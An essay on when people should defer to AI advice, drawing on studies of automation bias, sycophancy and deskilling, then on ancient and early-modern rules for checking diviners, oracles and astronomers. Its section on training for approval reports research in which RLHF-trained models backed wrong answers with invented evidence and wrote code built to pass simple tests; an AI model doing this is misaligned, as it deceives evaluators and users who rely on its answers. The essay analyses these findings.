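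A trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that AI advice can mislead people even when they are free to ignore it and have the training to spot its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial is small and the errors were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, so the gap doesn't predict how much harm a real system would do.

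People could protect themselves by checking AI advice, but few seem to. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source to verify it. Most searches matter little, so that figure alone doesn't show that people are reckless. They also cite research in which an explanation raised people's trust in an AI even when the explanation's content was random. This worries them because many chatbots now display a "chain of thought", a step-by-step text that the model produces before its answer. This text may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer, and users who read it may trust the answer more without being better able to check it.

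Users can also challenge the advice, just as a patient can ask a surgeon "Are you sure?" and may learn something from whether he hesitates. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's baseless", to 14 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models validated the user in 85 per cent of their replies, by apologising, praising or partly agreeing, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. They usually kept it even when they apologised outright.

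When Alnasser and colleagues put identical challenges to different models, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim 0.8 per cent of the time and a small DeepSeek model did so 40 per cent of the time. They did not set out to measure whether the models were right to hold firm or give way, but differences this large suggest that the response depends more on the model than on the claim. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46 per cent of the time after being asked "are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result. Whether a chatbot apologises or holds firm is therefore weak evidence of whether it was right.

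When users challenged advice on health, the models referred them to someone else, such as a doctor, in 57 per cent of replies. The figure was 49 per cent for legal advice and 6 per cent for plain factual questions across all fields. Referring a user to a doctor is sensible where one is available, but she can't check the doctor's advice either.

### Training for approval

The way developers train these systems may have made the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the judges approve of. If the judges can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the training rewards both.

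*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers after it was trained on human feedback. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer to a question about a long passage or a programming problem was right. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators approved more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and by 18 on the programs. Although nobody had asked them to deceive anyone, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

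Those models were small and are long out of date, and evaluators with a whole day would have caught more errors. The experiment is still useful because it isolates the cause. The evaluators had the same few minutes before and after training, so the answers themselves had become harder to judge.

Other studies have found related effects in larger models. According to Alnasser and colleagues, a paper by Sharma and colleagues that first appeared in 2023 traced models' habit of agreeing with users partly to biases in the human judgements used for training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), led by Hackenburg, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, however, some of the models that out-argued people were also more accurate than the people on average, while others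 were far less accurate. A developer can therefore build a model that is both persuasive and accurate, but the audience's approval won't show whether it has done so. Researchers have proposed other training signals, such as debates between two AI systems, to reduce the dependence on what a hurried judge finds convincing.

### Doctors who lose practice

Deference may also change the person who defers. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied this at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopy. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. One standard measure of skill is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

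In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopy patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common in both groups, then in about one in seventeen of the later patients, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

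That "if" is uncertain because the study is observational and had no comparable group of doctors working without AI over the same months. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. Only 19 experienced doctors took part, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have concentrated less after getting used to the software's prompts, and a lapse of attention is easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year could separate these explanations. Until somebody runs one, the result is a reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors work unaided.

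Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable answers remove people's incentive to understand the reasons behind them, so a whole profession could keep giving correct answers while fewer of its members knew why they were correct. The argument is philosophical, and no measurements support it yet.

### Ignoring good advice

People also defer too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They apparently tolerated errors from people that they wouldn't tolerate from a model.

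A more recent study found that people using language models identified medical conditions far less often than the models did alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers put the scenarios directly to the models, which included GPT-4o, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than a control group that used its usual methods. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not take up the model's correct suggestions.

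Users rejected advice only in the second of those failures, and distrust may have had little to do with it, since a user who gets several suggestions has to choose among them. But the loss is the same whatever the reason, and for a patient who needs a timely operation it can far exceed the harm from bad advice. Telling everybody to trust AI less would therefore help the doctors in Pakistan but harm some of the patients in Britain.

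### Should the AI's answer replace the doctor's?

One philosophical view, called preemption, gives a simple rule for how far to defer. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority's decision should replace the reasons on which the authority based it. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, they should not weigh her ruling together with their own views of the case, because she has already considered those views and they would be counting them twice. Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. When a patient recognises a doctor as an authority, the doctor's judgement replaces the patient's own evidence instead of adding to it. Grundmann takes a similar position on experts.

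The main argument for complete deference concerns track records. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always agreeing with it, because whenever you follow your own opinion instead, you are relying on the less reliable of the two.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this argument to AI systems that outperform human experts and then rejects it. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the adviser is an AI. Users may wrongly assume that such a successful system has already considered everything they know. Hesitation or poor logic can warn people that a human expert may be wrong, but Lange thinks AI systems give fewer such signs. (The apologies that Alnasser and colleagues counted are a partial exception, but they wouldn't help a user much.) And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict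 has no grounds for her belief except the system's record. Lange concludes that the AI's output should be a contributory reason, weighed with the user's other reasons.

A numerical example helps to decide between the two views. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly for 950 of every 1,000 patients, and a doctor does so for 850. Suppose also that the doctor is right about 40 of the 50 patients the AI gets wrong. She must then be wrong about 140 of the 950 patients it gets right, so the two disagree about 180.

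If she always follows the AI, 950 patients get the right answer. If she goes with her own view whenever they disagree, 850 get it. If she can't tell which disagreements she is right about and settles each one by tossing a coin, she corrects 20 of the AI's errors but introduces 70 of her own, so 900 patients get the right answer. The track-record argument is correct here, since compromising gives 50 fewer patients the right answer than always following the AI.

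Now suppose that she has some sense of when the AI is wrong. Perhaps the image is blurred, or she has examined the patient and the AI hasn't. If this leads her to overrule it for 30 of the 40 patients where she is right, and for 20 of the 140 where she is wrong, the total rises to 960. If she overrules it for 40 of the 140 instead of 20, the total falls to 940, and she would have done better to defer every time. If she overrules it for all of the 40 and none of the 140, the total is 990. Her doubts help only if she is more than three and a half times as likely to have them when the AI is wrong as when it is right (the ratio of 140 to 40). Whether she should overrule the AI therefore depends on how well she can tell which of its answers are wrong, and her being right 85 per cent of the time doesn't settle that.

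A simple rule is sometimes enough to decide when to defer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have had earlier surgery, which was rare in the AI's training data. The AI is right for 68 per cent of these patients and 98 per cent of the rest, or 95 per cent overall. If the doctor is right 85 per cent of the time in both groups, she should follow the AI for the 900 patients without earlier surgery and her own judgement for the other 100. This would give 967 patients the right answer, compared with 950 if she always followed the AI.

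Both views can accept this result, so the dispute is smaller than it looks. Someone who believes in preemption can answer that the AI was never an authority on patients with earlier surgery. Lange's own rule is preemption with four exceptions. The doctor should not defer if the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons the system probably did not consider. Otherwise she defers, without weighing her reasons against the AI's.

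The fourth exception is the easiest to abuse. A doctor who disagrees with the AI can nearly always think of something it might have missed, and if she acts on every such thought, she is back among those who do worse than 950. She can learn whether her doubts are reliable only by tracking how often they turn out to be right. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis and any doubts before they see the AI's answer, then check both against the outcome. This works only for conditions that eventually become obvious.

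It would also test the premise that the AI is better. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming AI had surpassed clinicians were designed well enough to show it. Many had only tested a system on data held back from its training set, which indicates little about how it will do with future patients.

Lange adds that his account would slow the loss of expertise, because doctors would have to stay alert for exceptions. But in the colonoscopy study, the doctors' unaided performance seems to have dropped even though the AI's output was already one reason among others. The software only marked suspicious spots, and the doctors still decided what they were. Keeping doctors involved may be necessary to preserve their skill, but it doesn't appear to be enough. They may also need regular practice without the AI.

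### Does somebody have to answer for the machine?

The doctor's calculation treats the AI as a device with an error rate. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that for science this leaves out trust. Many philosophers since Hardwig have held that researchers who can't check one another's work must trust one another, and that trust is more than reliance. A researcher who trusts a colleague not to fake the data can be betrayed, whereas a climber who relies on a rope can only be disappointed if it snaps. This kind of trust is appropriate only towards someone who can take responsibility.

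Ordinary instruments fit this picture. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope is trusting the engineers who designed it, and they do understand it. Many AI systems, however, are opaque even to their builders. Koskinen describes researchers who designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. They had a theory about why it worked but could not be certain. She argues that if no human can know all the relevant steps by which a system reaches its results, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for them, and scientists who use the system depend on something they can't trust.

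She anticipates the reply that scientists can test such systems thoroughly and rely on those that pass. She agrees that they do this, but objects that it explains reliance without explaining the trust that the standard account of science requires.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, thinks tested reliability is enough. He argues that scientists need compelling evidence that a system is reliable for the task at hand, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. His example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Nobody can fully explain how it reaches a given prediction. But every two years the organisers of an international contest give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, then score the predictions. AlphaFold2 was the first system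 to reach 90 on their 100-point scale, which researchers at the contest regarded as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

Other philosophers have taken Ortmann's side. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people, but denies that an AI system's opacity stops people from taking responsibility for it. Zakharova argues that even the hidden principles AlphaFold uses can count as scientific knowledge if they play the right part in the collective work of science. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, is closer to Koskinen in one respect, because he holds that the grounds on which scientists may rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

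Ortmann seems right that people may rely on a method nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. But his reply still requires someone to be accountable. It moves the responsibility from those who understand the system to those who tested it, and someone who reports test results dishonestly betrays her colleagues as surely as someone who fakes data. Koskinen also raises a valid objection, which testing for accuracy does not answer. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time may err by missing cancers or by sending healthy people for biopsies, and somebody has to decide which error is worse and answer for that decision.

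AlphaFold2 is also an unusually favourable example. The contest's judges can score its predictions because laboratories have already determined the structures, and AlphaFold2 attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, which gives biologists the kind of warning the doctor needed. Even so, the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of claims made for AI, reports a survey in which only 6 per cent of structural biologists usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. It adds that researchers are publishing more experimentally determined structures than before. The blog presents this as a sign of failure, but scientists may equally be using predictions as a starting point and checking the parts that matter. They can check because a laboratory can determine a protein's structure, whereas no laboratory can determine what would have happened if a patient had refused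 an operation.

### Conditions for trusting an AI source

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, try to describe what would make an AI source deserve trust. They focus on systems that pursue questions by themselves and change what other people know, as an AI scientist or journalist might. They think such a system should be demonstrably competent, and its claims should be falsifiable, so that others can show when they are wrong. It should also have what they call epistemically virtuous behaviours, roughly the habits of an honest and careful inquirer. They want people to be able to verify all three, and they want the system's goals to fit those of its users, such as understanding a subject as well as getting an answer.

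In the doctor's case, the system is competent in that it is right 95 per cent of the time. Falsifiability would let her find the 5 per cent of cases where it is wrong. A system could be competent without being falsifiable, and she would then have no better policy than to follow it every time and accept that about one patient in twenty will get the wrong answer.

Marchal and colleagues think even good systems need support around them. They propose technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to cope without AI. If the Polish result holds up, hospitals already need something like these sanctuaries, such as regular sessions in which doctors work without the software. The proposal comes from Google DeepMind and Google Research, whose parent company sells AI systems, so someone else would have to judge whether those systems meet the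 conditions.

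## How did early states handle diviners, oracles and astronomers?

More than four thousand years ago, kings were already relying on advisers they could not check. Wilhelmi (2015) traces the first known reference to divination to Ur-Nanše, who ruled the city of Lagash, in what is now Iraq, in the 26th century BC. One of his inscriptions records that an oracle confirmed a candidate as fit to be a priest. By the seventh century BC, such advisers formed a department of the Assyrian state. *The Assyrian King and his Scholars* describes a list of 36 court experts in five branches of learning, followed by smaller groups that included three "bird watchers" and three Egyptian scribes.

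Diviners, oracles and astronomers advised kings on wars, treaties and appointments. A king who believed that the gods sent the signs could hardly ignore this advice, but he also knew that an adviser might lie. Kings tried several rules to protect themselves.

### Diviners who could not confer

Assyrian kings asked many questions of specialists in extispicy, who killed a sheep and read the answer in its liver and lungs. One surviving query, Oracc's *SAA 04 301. Will Sin-tabni-uṣur Side with Šamaš-šumu-ukin?*, concerns a man's loyalty in a struggle between the Assyrian king and his brother, who ruled Babylon. The diviner noted a hole beside one part of the liver and an upper part that extended beyond the surface of the right lung, but the king had no way to tell what such marks meant.

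Diviners also had their own ambitions. The French Assyriologist Durand describes Haqba-Hammu, a diviner of the 18th century BC who married a local princess, led military operations and became king of Karanâ with Babylon's help.

An Assyrian text known as the Sin of Sargon describes a king who kept his diviners apart when he consulted them. King Sargon II had died on campaign in 705 BC, and his people never recovered his body for burial. His son Sennacherib wanted to know which sin had caused this. *The Early Iron Age Revival of State, V* (2018) reproduces a translation in which Sennacherib gathers the diviners, divides them into groups so that they cannot approach or speak to one another, and then has them investigate his father's sins. The tablet has gaps, and modern editors supplied the number of groups, three or four. Scribes may have written the text after Sennacherib's death. If so,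 it shows what Assyrians thought a careful king would do, and Sennacherib may never have done it.

The rule separating the diviners into groups guarded against collusion and was a reasonable test of their honesty and care. Diviners who could talk to each other might agree on an answer that pleased the king or ruined a rival. When they were kept apart, a group that invented a result risked being contradicted by the others. Diviners learned from shared manuals, so honest groups examining the same liver should mostly have agreed, and a group that disagreed had either misread the signs or lied about them.

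Comparing the groups' answers did not test whether livers reveal sins. Suppose that each group had a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their mistakes were unrelated. Each "yes" would then multiply the odds that the true answer was "yes" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and three would multiply them by nearly 13. But if the liver has nothing to do with the question, a group is as likely to say "yes" when the truth is "no" as when it is "yes", so no number of answers changes the odds. The groups might still agree every time, because they had all learned the same rules for reading the same marks.

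Keeping diviners apart does not prevent bias if each can guess what the king wants to hear. Hallo (2005), in *Before Tea Leaves*, describes the Assyrian court of 652–648 BC as determined to go to war but short of public support, which a diviner's promise of victory helped to supply.

### Checking a prophet with a sheep

In Mari, a city on the Euphrates, the palace had to deal with prophets as well as diviners. Diviners needed sheep and training, but a prophet only had to claim that a god had spoken. *Water beneath Straw* (Sasson, 1995) translates a letter reporting that a woman of the god Dagan had warned that the king's partners in a peace negotiation were deceiving him, and that he must not swear a binding oath without consulting God. The official who wrote the letter had given her a garment and a brooch at her request, and he left the decision to the king. Ignoring her could lead the king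 into a trap, but heeding a false warning could lose him the peace.

The writer of such a letter usually said who the prophet was, how the message had come and what the god had said, and often added a view on how far to believe it. Sometimes he enclosed a lock of the prophet's hair and a piece of garment hem. These stood in for the prophet while a diviner asked the gods about the message again, usually by examining a sheep's entrails. This protected the king from invented or misunderstood messages and left the final judgment to someone on his own staff.

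The second test could improve the advice only if it approved a larger share of true prophecies than of false ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 prophecies are true and the diviner approves 50 at random. On average, he approves 10 true ones and 40 false ones. The king then has half as many prophecies to consider, but still only one in five is true, and 10 true warnings have been discarded.

### What was Croesus cooking?

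Croesus, the sixth-century BC king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tried to test oracles with a question whose answer he would know. He was thinking of attacking Persia. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, he first sent envoys to several oracles to ask, on the hundredth day after they left, what he was doing at that moment. In the translation on Perseids, he decided what he would do only after the envoys had gone. On the appointed day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The priestess at Delphi replied that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and bronze above.

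The test guarded well against fraud and guesswork, because the envoys could not reveal an answer they did not know and nobody would guess tortoise and lamb by luck.

Croesus's real question was whether to send an army against the Persians. He then put it to Delphi and to the oracle of Amphiaraus, which had also satisfied him. Both answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He thought they meant the Persian empire, so he went to war, and he lost his own empire.

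The test had covered a question about the present with one definite answer, so Croesus could check the reply against it. His real question was about the future, and the reply would come true if either Persia or Lydia fell. Only a war that destroyed neither could have proved it wrong. Neither oracle had told him whether to march. He could have noticed the ambiguity by listing the ways the war might end and asking which of them the reply ruled out. The oracles' agreement didn't help, since both had used the same ambiguous phrase. Herodotus later has Delphi make much the same complaint, that Croesus should have sent again to ask whose empire was meant.

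Historians have good reason to doubt the story. Herodotus wrote about a century after the events, and a tale in which Delphi sees through a bronze lid and is never wrong served Delphi's interests. Joseph Fontenrose, who catalogued the oracle's known replies in 1978, concluded that its genuine answers were mostly plain instructions about worship and that ambiguous prophecies belonged largely to legend. The classicist Arieti reads the episode as a portrait of a man pulled in opposite directions. The rich gifts that Croesus sent to Delphi are more credible than the test, since Greek visitors could see treasures there that carried his name. Even as fiction, the story shows that Greeks of the fifth century BC understood that a source could pass a fair test and still mislead the person who set it.

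### Rome's locked books

The Roman state owned the Sibylline Books, a collection of Greek oracles in verse. According to Roman tradition, it acquired them through pressure selling. In the version in Diotima's *Aulus Gellius 1.19*, an old woman offers King Tarquin nine books. When he refuses her price, she burns three and asks the same for the other six, then burns three more. He finally pays the original price for the last three, having learned nothing more about their contents, only that few were left.

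A priestly college kept the Sibylline Books in the temple of Jupiter. It grew from two members under the kings to ten in the early Republic and fifteen in the late Republic, according to Macquarie University's ancient history blog. Even these priests could not consult the Books without the Senate's approval, according to EBSCO's *Sibylline Books*. When lightning struck a temple or some other alarming sign appeared, the Senate could order a consultation. The priests looked for a relevant passage and reported to the Senate, which decided what to do. It might order public prayers, a banquet for the gods or a new cult, and in a few desperate cases it had people sacrificed.

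This arrangement guarded against private use of prophecy. In a city frightened by plague or defeat, an ambitious man with a suitable verse could do great damage, so the Senate gave official standing only to verses he could not reach. The arrangement also slowed everyone down, because a consultation required a vote, a search and a second debate.

Restricting access to the Sibylline Books determined who could use their advice, but did not test whether it was true. If a plague ended after the prayers, nobody could say whether it would have ended anyway. Secrecy also made fraud easier, because senators who never saw the text could not tell whether the priests had found a passage or made it up. In 44 BC a rumour spread that Lucius Cotta, one of the fifteen priests who kept the Books, would propose making Julius Caesar king because the Books said only a king could defeat the Parthians. Cicero,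 who disliked the idea intensely, pointed out in *On Divination* that whoever wrote the verses had left out all persons and dates so that they would seem to have foretold whatever happened. Although he thought the prophecy worthless, he still cared who could announce it and wanted the Books kept under the Senate's control.

The Romans did test whether verses were authentic. Fire destroyed most of the collection in 83 BC, and the state sent envoys around Italy, Greece and Asia Minor to gather replacements. Greek Reporter's *The Greek Oracle Books Ancient Rome Consulted When in Crisis* (2024) says that many of the Sibylline books then in circulation were fakes. Augustus banned private copies and ordered people to hand them in by a fixed day for burning. The verses that passed as genuine went into two gilt cases beneath a statue of Apollo. But an authentic verse could still be wrong. The state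 went on consulting the collection under the same rules after replacing nearly all of it, which suggests that nobody was measuring how well the old verses had worked.

### A shadow in Beijing

China's emperors issued an official calendar every year, and literate households used it to plan their days. Errors in the calendar embarrassed the dynasty, since it was supposed to show that the emperor kept human affairs in harmony with the heavens. From 1644 a Jesuit missionary, Johann Adam Schall von Bell, ran the Astronomical Bureau, which used European methods to produce the calendar. In 1664 Yang Guangxian, a scholar who held no office, accused him of sedition and serious errors in his work.

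Jami (2015), in *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)*, follows the historian Huang Yi-Long in treating as most damaging the charge that the Bureau had chosen the wrong time for an infant prince's funeral. Yang claimed that this had killed the prince's mother and then the emperor. Both had died of smallpox, and no observation could have settled whether the funeral's timing contributed to their deaths. The four regents who governed for the child emperor Kangxi spared Schall but had five of his Christian colleagues beheaded. They made Yang director, although he protested that he lacked the technical knowledge.

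Yang left the calculations to others and spent several years on a supposedly ancient method of detecting the seasons with pitch pipes. When it produced nothing, he said the technique had been lost for 1,200 years. In August 1668 his deputy, Wu Mingxuan, reported that the Bureau's own calendars contradicted one another. By then Kangxi was 14 and had formally begun to rule, though the regent Oboi still held most of the power.

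On Christmas Day he sent four officials to the house where three Jesuits were living under arrest. One of them, Ferdinand Verbiest, had been Schall's assistant. Another, Gabriel de Magalhães, is the main witness to what followed. *The letter of Gabriel de Magalhães 2 January 1669* (Cullen, 2023) contains a translation of his account. Magalhães hoped to encourage his fellow Jesuits and plainly despised Yang, but Cullen finds that other sources do not contradict his account where they can be compared.

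Verbiest began by criticising the new calendar. He showed the officials that, among other faults, it had two spring equinoxes, and they laughed at its stupidity. Cullen notes that listing two was common practice, because Chinese calendars marked the seasons at average positions of the sun. The officials knew too little to tell this convention from a mistake.

The next day the emperor asked how anyone could tell true astronomy from false. Verbiest proposed that the officials choose a gnomon (an upright post) of any height and name a day. Each astronomer would predict the length of its noon shadow, and whoever made the largest error would have the worst astronomy. Yang and Wu told the emperor they knew the method and accepted the test. When the time came, Yang would not say whether he could do it and Wu admitted that he could not, so only Verbiest made predictions.

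The length of a shadow equals the height of the post divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. The first trial used a post of 8.49 *chi* (about 2.7 metres), and Verbiest predicted a shadow of 16.66 *chi*, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. An error of one degree would have moved the end of the shadow by more than 20 centimetres, which officials with no mathematics could have seen. After the measurement, Yang and Wu objected that the shadow was really 2.9 or 1.9 centimetres longer. A shadow has a blurred edge, and Verbiest used a diagram to show the officials which part of the edge he had measured.

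For the second trial, on 28 December, Magalhães and a carpenter built a gnomon on a table with levelling screws. Verbiest marked his prediction with a line across the table beforehand, and about a hundred people watched the shadow reach it. Before the third trial, the Jesuits sealed the instrument at the observatory and the officials posted guards overnight. Verbiest was right again, and by then his rivals had conceded.

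The trial worked because anybody could watch it, even though only astronomers could follow the underlying argument. Verbiest predicted the length of the post's shadow before noon and could not reinterpret his prediction afterwards, whereas Delphi could reinterpret its prophecy that a great empire would fall. The emperor set the height of the post for the first trial, so Verbiest could not rely on a memorised figure. The result came within a day, and his rivals had agreed to the terms before they knew who would win.

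But he had also proposed those terms. The historian Chu Pingyi argues that Verbiest's real victory was getting the emperor to accept a test that Verbiest had chosen. Jami replies that the emperor had asked for proof he could see for himself, because neither he nor his officials understood astronomy. Both points seem right. The demand for visible proof was reasonable, but the test that Yang and Wu failed was easier than it looked and left a great deal unchecked. In late December the sun's noon height barely changes from day to day, so somebody who had measured one day's shadow could have scaled it to a post of a different height and come within a centimetre or two, without being able to calculate a calendar.

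*Ferdinand Verbiest and the 'Muslim astronomical system' of Wu Mingxuan, 1669* (Cullen and Jami, 2023) describes Verbiest's shadow predictions as decidedly peripheral to the dynasty's need for a reliable calendar, and the court seems to have agreed. The Kangxi emperor gave Verbiest no post for them, but ordered him to list the errors in Wu's calendars and passed the list to his highest council. The council replied that the points were too subtle for it to judge and proposed comparing both men's figures with the sky. In February 1669 the emperor named twenty senior officials to do so.

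After further tests, a committee recommended putting Verbiest in charge of the calendar. The emperor sent the committee back to find solid grounds for reversing the verdict of 1665. It consulted astronomers whom Yang had promoted, and they too sided with Verbiest. These checks did not correct Verbiest's repeated claim to the court that Wu relied on a Muslim system of astronomy. Cullen and Jami conclude that Wu was using a version of the old Ming dynasty system.

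Politics also helped Verbiest. The regents had condemned Schall, so a reversal weakened them, and two months after Verbiest's appointment Kangxi had Oboi arrested. Kangxi had also called Yang a petty man to his face before the shadow tests. The emperor may well have wanted Verbiest to win, but a test with a hundred witnesses gave him a better reason to choose Verbiest than his own preference.

### What did each rule test?

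| Place | Rule | What it guarded against | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria | Keep the diviners apart | Collusion | A sign that means nothing |
| Lydia | Ask something whose answer the king knows | Fraud and lucky guesses | An ambiguous answer to a harder question |
| Rome | Lock up the text and consult it only on the Senate's order | Private use of prophecy | False verses, or priests who misreport them |
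| China | Predict in public before the event | Claims to skill that the adviser lacks | Errors on matters outside the trial |

Croesus and Kangxi checked answers against something they could observe. Sennacherib only compared his advisers with one another, which could expose a liar but not a worthless method, and the Roman Senate's rule involved no comparison. Croesus and Kangxi therefore had better tests of competence, though each test covered only the kind of question the ruler had thought to ask.

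Assyrian kings could have used their records to check how accurate their diviners were. Clerks wrote down the question and the marks on the liver, and time would show whether an official stayed loyal. A king could have gone back to the tablets a few years later and counted how often each diviner had been right, which he could not learn by keeping the diviners separate. Before asking about Persia, Croesus could have asked Delphi a few small questions about the coming month and insisted on answers that could turn out wrong.

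Rome had less room for improvement, because its priests recommended rituals and nobody could observe what would have happened without them. Part of the Astronomical Bureau's work was just as hard to check. Besides calculating the motions of the sun and planets, the Bureau worked out which days were lucky for which activities and printed them in the calendar. Verbiest could show officials in a courtyard where a shadow would fall, but neither he nor Yang could have shown them that a prince's funeral was held at the wrong hour.

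## What can a layperson judge from outside, and how far does a good record go?

Verbiest's shadow let officials who knew no astronomy see which astronomer was better. Most audiences have no such test to hand, and must judge a source by whatever they can see of it. Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- how the experts argue for their own views and against each other's
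- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what credentials they have and how other experts rate them
- what interests or biases may affect them
- how often they have been right before

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Levy (2024) describes how a determined impostor could defeat each item on the same list.

### How to fake an expert

A patient who hears two surgeons debate usually can't tell whether their premises are true, but she may notice that one answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman treats this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first surgeon knows more. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, because coached witnesses can produce those too. Levy thinks novices can rarely tell a real answer to an objection from a smooth reply, and expects a well-prepared debater to look better than a real expert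 unless the expert is also good at debating.

Agreement among experts is easier to look up. If nine out of ten surgeons would operate, that should count as evidence for operating. But if eight of the nine are repeating what the other one told them, the patient has only two independent opinions, one for operating and one against. A source can therefore make agreement look broader than it is by recruiting followers.

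A diploma shows that established members of a profession were satisfied with someone's training, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their credentials. Impostors can also set up institutes, award each other prizes, and recruit people whose credentials are real. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who lent his name to campaigns that disputed mainstream science.

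Evidence about a source's interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman reports a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies pay for analyses of drugs they already expect to do well. A source can also hide its interests, or accuse its rivals of having financial interests too, since scientists need grants. The tobacco industry spent a great deal on research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and the findings were true but drew attention away from cigarettes.

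Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Many questions, such as which of thousands of medicines will help a patient, have so many possible answers that nobody could keep getting them right by luck. Experts who have proved themselves can also train others and vouch for them, which gives a novice some reason to trust people with no record of their own. But sources can publish their successes and hide their failures, or stick to easy questions. A swindler can even produce a perfect record without any skill at prediction. He writes to 1,024 investors, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, he does the same with only the investors who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one investor has seen him get ten predictions right in a row.

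### When bad mathematics reads well

Because of AI, the way a source argues is now much weaker evidence of whether it is right. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* (February 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too. They emphasised the wrong things, so experienced readers could often spot a bad proof from its style. Tao said that "AI has broken that signal", because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

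Suppose an editor receives 100 proofs, of which 20 are correct. If 90 per cent of the correct proofs but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones are well written, she can put aside the badly written ones and read the other 34, of which 18 are correct. If an AI writes up all 100, and 90 per cent of both the correct and the wrong ones are well written, she has to read 90 to find the same 18. She can't check any more proofs than before, and the quality of the writing no longer helps her choose which ones to check.

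Good exposition has never proved that the mathematics is right. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993 to thunderous applause, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took him another year to repair. Good exposition was still useful evidence, because it was hard to fake without knowing some mathematics. If ChatGPT writes a false proof well, most readers will not notice the failure. Levy, writing in 2024, says he can easily tell when ChatGPT breaks down because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all, but that is true of only some breakdowns.

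### Does a novice need expertise to use the evidence?

Levy accepts that Goldman listed the right kinds of evidence and that people use them, but he denies that they help someone who doesn't know whom to trust. Suppose she learns that most climate scientists agree, and a critic tells her that the agreement is groupthink. To answer him, she must know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. Some reliance is proper, since a biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and the right amount differs from field to field. Only someone who knows the field well can judge whether climate scientists rely on each other too much.

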